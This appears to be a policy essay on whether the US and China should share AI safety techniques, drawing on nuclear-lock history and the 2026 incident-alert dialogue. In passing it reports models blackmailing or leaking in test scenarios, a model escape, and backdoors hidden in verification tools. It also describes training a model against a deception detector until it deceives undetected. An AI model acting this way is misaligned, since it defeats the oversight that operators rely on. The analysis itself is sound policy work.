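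Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. In 2021 the NSCAI commissioners thought arms control of AI weapons was technically impossible to verify, because inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice. They still recommended developing ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details. Such a check doesn't improve the weapon, and if it supports an agreement to limit AI, it should make both sides less bold.

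The table ranks these techniques from safest to riskiest to share. The order is a judgment based on public descriptions, and the top three are close in risk.

| Technique | Improves the rival's AI? | What it could expose | Encourages riskier use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Hardly | Weak points that nobody has fixed | Hardly |
| Verification of agreements | Hardly | Data centers and chips | Probably the reverse |
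| Protection of weights | No, but helps the rival keep secrets | Gaps in the giver's own security | Slightly |
| Safeguards against misuse | Little | Ways around the safeguards | Yes, through wider release |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, as training material | Expert knowledge of weapons or hacking | Depends on the result |
| Interpretability | Occasionally, and unpredictably | Little, if only the methods are shared | Yes, if it gives confidence |
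| RLHF | Yes, directly | Data and training methods | Yes |

The best candidates for a "PAL for AI" are near the top, but they protect the least against a model that behaves badly while its rightful owner controls it. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong somewhere.

### How Bucknall and colleagues rated four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues instead asked what two rivals would risk by doing safety research together. They considered four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI, help one rival catch up with the other, expose sensitive information, or give a participant a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then rated four areas of research.

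| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

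They favor verification because it confirms a claim a developer has already made. For example, confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset need not reveal anything new, whereas finding out what data it used would. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

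Some verification work is riskier. Methods that try to prove mathematically how a system will behave could uncover properties that its developers didn't know about. Inspectors in a data center might learn what security systems it has, and designing a check that runs on a chip could require detailed knowledge of the chip. A participant might also build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

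Protocols are shared written definitions and procedures, such as what counts as an "AI incident" or what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know, though this also limits what a rival can learn from them. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used standards to favor their own industries.

Shared infrastructure scores worse because it is so versatile. A computing cluster built for safety research can train a dangerous model just as well. But the category also includes the software that runs evaluations, such as Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*, and Bucknall and colleagues think this software is much less sensitive than the tests themselves. The tests also vary in risk, and a test for biased answers carries little of the risk of a test about weapons.

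The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, and none is higher than "moderate". They also leave out the risk that a safety technique makes people bolder in using AI, which a full assessment would rate in a fifth column. A protocol that reveals nothing could still persuade a general that an AI system is ready for the battlefield. RAND, which also favors nontechnical topics, accepts that some of those topics could have this effect.

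### Whether more capable models are also safer

RAND's examples show that safety work can improve capability, but not how often it does. Researchers have studied the related question of whether models that do well on tests of general ability also do well on tests of safety. If they always did, safety tests would measure little more than capability, and it would be hard to help a rival make its models safer without also making them more capable.

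*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and reported that scores on many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, correlated highly with general capability. The title refers to the risk that developers could present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

Later studies found a much weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models were to behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity. The correlation between safety and a popular measure of general ability was only about 0.10, which means that differences in ability accounted for about 1 percent (0.10 squared) of the variation in safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most able models and among the least safe.

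Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that whether more capable models score better on safety tests depends heavily on what the test measures. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through several safety tests and compared the results with scores on examinations of general and scientific knowledge. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges which were unsafe. General knowledge correlated strongly with how well models sorted the records overall (a rank correlation of 0.71), but only weakly with how well they recognized harmless records as harmless (0.16). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44).

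A plausible explanation is that spotting danger is a skill, so a more capable model does it better, whereas declining to blackmail someone depends on the model's inclinations. If so, helping a model recognize danger will overlap with capability more than helping it show restraint. The evidence is thin because 20 or so models is a small sample. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety measures when they had seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared when they had 18 (0.02).

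They also found that R-Judge's main score can be misleading. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of a model's warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches. Of the 571 records, 52.7 percent are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 real models scored lower. A government that used only this score to judge whether its help had made a rival's AI safer could easily mistake a greater tendency to answer "unsafe" for an improvement in safety.

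*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability, but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model by a wide margin, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that scored more than a point lower on capability.

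These links may be weak partly because "safety" covers many different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same kind of capability ranked models in similar orders, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. Safety tests that rank models differently can't all closely match capability rankings. According to the study, these differences don't make them bad tests, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

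The weak correlations make it more believable that a rival could have very capable AI that isn't safe, and so might need help. They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular safety technique would make the rival's AI more capable. Brake quality and engine power might be uncorrelated across cars, yet a lighter metal could improve both. To find out what a technique does, researchers would have to apply it to a model and measure safety and capability before and after.

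*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict. So developers can improve safety without waiting for a better model, although the finding doesn't show that the training left capability unchanged.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Under American law, a fact about a warhead's safety switch is secret until officials release it, so the United States could decide whether to tell Moscow about coded locks. But universities and companies publish much of their AI safety research, and researchers in rival countries often work together. Any Chinese engineer can already read about RLHF, for example. For published techniques, the United States can still decide whether to help a rival apply them and whether to restrict future papers.

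Private companies hold most of the unpublished AI research. Kennedy could order PALs for every American weapon in NATO commands, and his officials knew how the locks worked. A president today who wanted to give China the best available filter for dangerous requests would first have to get it from a company that probably wouldn't show it even to its American competitors. Companies can also disclose information that a government might have preferred to keep secret. OpenAI itself told European regulators about the escape of July 2026.

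Software also costs almost nothing to copy. Kennedy's PAL program was slow and expensive because technicians had to fit a device to each weapon. A developer can install a new filter on thousands of machines in an afternoon. This makes shared safety technology cheaper and quicker to adopt, at least when the recipient has the skill to adapt it.

But easy copying also weakens locks. A thief who defeats the PAL on a stolen warhead has one warhead, whereas someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model can give the unprotected model to everyone. A safety technique can spread in the same way to countries and groups the giver never meant to help. NSCAI called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" for this reason.

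The American rules for cooperation with Russia also depended on everyone knowing which objects were warheads, because officials told scientists not to improve the performance of Russian warheads. Governments have no similar agreement about which AI systems are weapons. According to NSCAI, they had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and autonomous weapons are a much narrower category than AI. A language model that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or help an army exploit them. A ban on improving a rival's "AI weapons" would therefore either cover nearly all AI or leave out general-purpose models with important military uses.

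The National Institute for Public Policy, which is skeptical of arms control for AI, argues that governments can't count and cap AI as they do missiles, because it is a general-purpose capability. On this view, the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. If that is right, the case for AI treaties is weaker, but safety techniques are also less dangerous to share, because a paper about filters doesn't give a rival any of those resources. RAND's example of more efficient designs is a partial exception, since a country short of chips benefits most from needing fewer of them.

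### Open sharing or withholding

The first reason to share safety techniques is that a rival's accident could do harm abroad. RAND mentions crises that begin when autonomous military systems fail, and large accidents involving AI that the world economy has come to depend on. If models don't automatically become safer as they become more capable, as most of the recent studies suggest, China could build very powerful models on its own and still lack good ways to control them.

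Publishing code also addresses the worry that Pakistani officers had about hidden switches in American locks. A Chinese laboratory can read the code, compile it and test it itself. It can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, but outsiders from many countries will be looking for one too. People checking the code also find unintentional mistakes, which benefits the country that published it.

The first argument for withholding a safety technique is that a government or company can always publish it later but can't undo publication. This matters most for interpretability, where nobody knows in advance which finding will make AI more efficient. Publishing the details of a safeguard can also help the people it is supposed to stop. And a modest improvement in reliability might persuade a cautious military to use AI for more important tasks, which makes a disaster more likely in some models of an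 AI race.

Supporters of sharing often reply that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these things themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but answers that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

The possibility of independent discovery does little to support either sharing or withholding a technique. Suppose Chinese researchers would find a technique in six months. Sharing it now gives up at most six months of advantage and prevents at most six months of avoidable accidents. If they would find it in three months, both numbers fall by half. Faster progress makes a month's lead more valuable but also makes a month of poorly controlled AI more dangerous, so it doesn't clearly favor withholding. The decision depends on how much a technique adds to capability compared with how much it reduces the risk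 of accidents, which varies by technique.

Sharing incident reports and verification tools adds almost nothing to a rival's AI capabilities, so there is little reason to keep them secret once companies have fixed the weaknesses that a report would reveal. However, the details of filters, test questions about weapons and the best methods for drawing out a model's abilities could help an attacker or a rival developer immediately. A country can usually recommend that others use filters and tests without handing over its own.

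Interpretability is the hardest case. A reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators would be among the most useful things one country could give another, since neither wants to be deceived by its own AI. But it would also give a military more confidence in its AI, and a developer could train a model against the detector until the model learned to deceive undetected. Sharing the general method but keeping some detectors private would reduce that second risk, though the rival would then have to build and test its own.

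## How AI safety knowledge can pass between the United States and China

What a rival learns about a safety technique also depends on how the knowledge is shared. An American official could warn Beijing that an AI model had escaped from a test without explaining how the model works. American engineers who spent a year building a monitoring system with Chinese colleagues would almost certainly reveal more. The table lists possible forms of exchange from least to most revealing. The order is a judgment, and a very detailed alert could reveal more than a vague article.

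| Form of exchange | What the giver discloses | Nuclear precedent | AI counterpart between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That something has gone wrong | The US-Soviet accident agreement of 1971 | Agreed in September 2026, but not known to be working |
| Published concepts | An idea, to everyone at once | Speeches and articles about the PAL | Yes, in research papers and open code |
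| Shared test methods | How to check a device or a model | The swap of warhead alarms between Sandia and VNIIA | Expected by the US Treasury Secretary in November 2026 |
| Yes-or-no guidance | Expert judgment of the other side's design | Negative guidance for France | None publicly known |
| Joint engineering | Know-how and working habits | TOBOS, the monitoring system for Russian warhead containers | None publicly known |

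Under yes-or-no guidance on AI, a Chinese company might describe how it plans to train a model, and an American specialist might reply that the plan will teach the model to hide its mistakes. That answer could save the company a very expensive training run. But, as with France, each side would have to draw on its own secrets. Neither government has publicly proposed this kind of guidance.

Official diplomacy in 2026 has concentrated on alerts, which disclose the least.

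### The accident agreement of 1971

On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each government promised to keep up its own protections against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to:

- tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, and try to make its own weapon harmless or destroy it;
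- tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, and this could create such a risk;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other country.

Urgent messages would mainly go over the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union had set up in 1963. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either government could volunteer information or ask for it. If a warhead had exploded at a Soviet air base and nobody in Moscow had known whose it was, the Soviet government would at least have had an agreed way to ask the United States.

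The agreement required very little of either side. Neither had to admit inspectors or explain why a weapon had failed. Because the agreement covered only incidents that might lead to nuclear war, the Americans did not have to report the dented warhead on the USS Luce. The weakness is that the country that has the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, and may prefer to keep quiet.

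After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, until after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. The 1971 agreement did not cover the accident because no weapon was involved. The United States and China both joined the IAEA's convention on accident warnings that followed Chernobyl, so each has already accepted that a rival should be told about one kind of accident.

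### Calls that nobody answered

An alert is useful only if the other government answers it. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts the next year, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. American officials had similar trouble in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. In February 2023 an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defense minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense.

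Some calls between the two militaries have reached the right person. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. Nobody knows whether the calls prevented anything.

The failures were political rather than technical. China's leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say, and officials below them had no authority to improvise. Chinese officials have also complained that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. Some Americans had the same worry about risk compensation when it came to sharing PALs.

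The Belgrade case is discouraging for AI because the country at fault was the one calling. An AI alert would often come from a government whose model had just harmed the country receiving it. A victim may not want to hear an explanation at that moment, or may not believe it.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. President Trump and President Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to start new talks on AI safety, but Lim and Kok write that they discussed the idea without making it formal.

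On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

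Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on September 25 and 26 the two governments published nearly identical commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the White House called AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

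The Chinese side had a fairly detailed agenda for the November AI talks with the United States. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people involved in the negotiations. It suggests that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.

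On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than an alert because it would pass on some knowledge of how to prevent accidents. It would still be modest if each country tested only its own models.

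Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favored at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

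The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments treat this as a commitment, it is broader than the understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported Xi's general principle without mentioning a military agreement. On November 28, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

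### Whether the November session took place

Public reports do not make clear whether the promised dialogue session took place in November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss runaway AI agents and an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). He traveled there with Trump, and AI came up between the leaders. But Xinhua's account of the summit mentioned neither a session nor the emergency line, and Reuters' coverage of Bessent's remarks after the trip did not mention a session. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for November.

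Officials may have met unannounced on the sidelines of the summit, but neither government is known to have published any result, such as a list of reportable incidents or an exchange of testing methods. According to Bessent, the understanding on military decisions came from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not identify who would staff the US-China channel for AI alerts or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Treasury leads the American side. In late September, China had not named an office to take the calls, according to the Huxiu blog post *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Trade officials started this dialogue and may be good at keeping it going when other contacts break down. But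 they are poorly suited to working out whether an attack on a power company came from a rogue AI agent, so they would need technical staff on call.

### What would count as an incident

The 1971 agreement had a fairly clear threshold, a risk of nuclear war. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which AI incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

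Published counts of AI incidents depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Huxiu's blogger cites a Stanford report that counted 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025, and a British research organization, CLTR, that counted 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026 alone. Some of the gap may be real growth, but the two organizations were also counting different things. If every case on the British list had triggered an alert, officials would have received about ten a day that month (306/31) and would soon have stopped reading them. If the threshold for alerts is very high, the channel may go unused until a crisis, when nobody has any practice in using it.

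According to Huxiu, the governments also disagreed about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat, and China did not want one side to set the threshold alone. The Soviet-American solution let each country judge its own incidents. This rule is easy to accept, but it gives one side no remedy if the other does not report an incident.

AI makes the problem harder because an American company may know about an escaped model days before any official does, whereas in 1971 each government would normally have been the first to hear of an accident with its own warheads. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a missing element. An alert system would need a way to require companies to inform their own government quickly, and neither government has announced anything about this.

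The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe the alert. Suppose an American model escapes and breaks into a Chinese bank. Washington says this was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. The Americans could make the claim more believable by sending technical details that help the bank block the model, but those details might also reveal how the model gets into other systems. The Soviet Union and the United States had a similar problem with rogue missiles, which they partly addressed by promising to try to destroy such a missile.

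A near miss in 2026 suggests another use for the line. The Huxiu post recounts a CNN report, based on four sources, that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were gathering to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. The blogger infers from the dates that the episode led to the incident channel, but neither government has publicly connected the two.

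An accident alert would not have prevented the boarding, because the Americans did not know the AI had made an error until the analyst caught it. Asking Beijing about the ship might have helped, although the answer could have been slow or untrue. The 1971 agreement allowed for questions as well as warnings. The public wording of the 2026 agreement is broad enough to include questions, but officials have talked mostly about warnings.

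Even with these gaps, an alert channel is probably the easiest form of exchange to set up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. He suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed classes of incident. Officials could write these down without discussing how any model works.

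### New chip limits and the distillation dispute

The two governments have pursued this cooperation while fighting over the technology. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Analysts expected the restrictions to strain the truce between the countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

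The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". It has also accused the United States of holding back Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

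Distillation makes it risky to let a rival country test a model. French scientists could learn from a few American answers about their own warhead designs, and an AI developer can learn far more from millions of a model's answers. If Chinese testers could question an unreleased American model, its developer would have trouble telling a safety test from an attempt to copy the model. The developer could limit the number of questions, but a thorough test may need a lot of them. Each country could instead run agreed tests on its own models. This avoids the risk of copying, but the other country would have to trust the results.

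Neither dispute had stopped the official dialogue by late November. Bessent and He met 12 days after the distillation accusation, and the leaders met three days after the chip announcement. The US Trade Representative had kept chip controls off the September agenda, according to Huxiu. This is a better result than in 1999, when the Cox Committee's accusations of theft ended the exchange between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories. But a dialogue is easier to keep going when the two sides share so little through it, and the next accusation would be much more likely to disrupt a program in which engineers visited each other's companies.

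### The reasons each government gives

Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also insisted that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. According to Chow, former American officials have also argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weak points. Chinese officials who hear this argument have a good reason to say less in the talks. American officials also hoped to learn about weapons programs from the safety talks with France and Russia.

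Trump has been less consistent. On the morning of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Five days later, after the White House had announced the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. By November he favored minimal guardrails but still opposed strong regulation. These positions are compatible if he sees alerts and talks as harmless and objects only to rules that would slow American companies. They give Chinese planners little reason to count on anything more ambitious than alerts and talks.

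The Chinese government describes the dialogue as part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called the dialogue a path toward AI that benefits everyone, but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing objects to safety proposals that would keep China behind. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and continued chip restrictions on China. The foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

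Both governments can accept alerts because they don't limit American companies or hold back Chinese ones. Most deeper forms of exchange would require at least one government to give up something it says it wants.

### Contacts below the governments

Experts from the two countries have talked about AI for years. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on R. David Edelman's seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and discusses shared worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Since 2023, leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

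Other contacts are less formal. Yuyuan Tantian reported conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial dialogues and several organizations that act as go-betweens. Jerry McNerney, a state senator in California, suggested that his state could build trust with China first, because the federal government might move slowly. Researchers from the two countries also write papers together and read each other's work, which Soviet and American warhead designers could not do in 1962.

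These contacts help people agree on definitions and pass on ideas. They also give officials someone to ask when they need to know whether a proposal is serious, as the Pugwash meetings did for the PAL. But they are very different from the working relationships behind TOBOS, whose engineers worked inside the weapons institutions and had permission to discuss agreed subjects. Most people in an unofficial dialogue have no control over the most advanced models, and a company researcher who attends can't hand over the company's unpublished methods.

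The nearest equivalent in AI would be joint safety work between companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI and Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. No such work is publicly known. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to keep its lead, although both have called for cooperation with China on safety. If Jeffrey Ding is right that complex safety technology passes only between experts who have worked together, the United States and China are not ready to share it. They could start building those relationships with a routine task, such as reporting incidents on a common form, provided that people from the laboratories fill it in.
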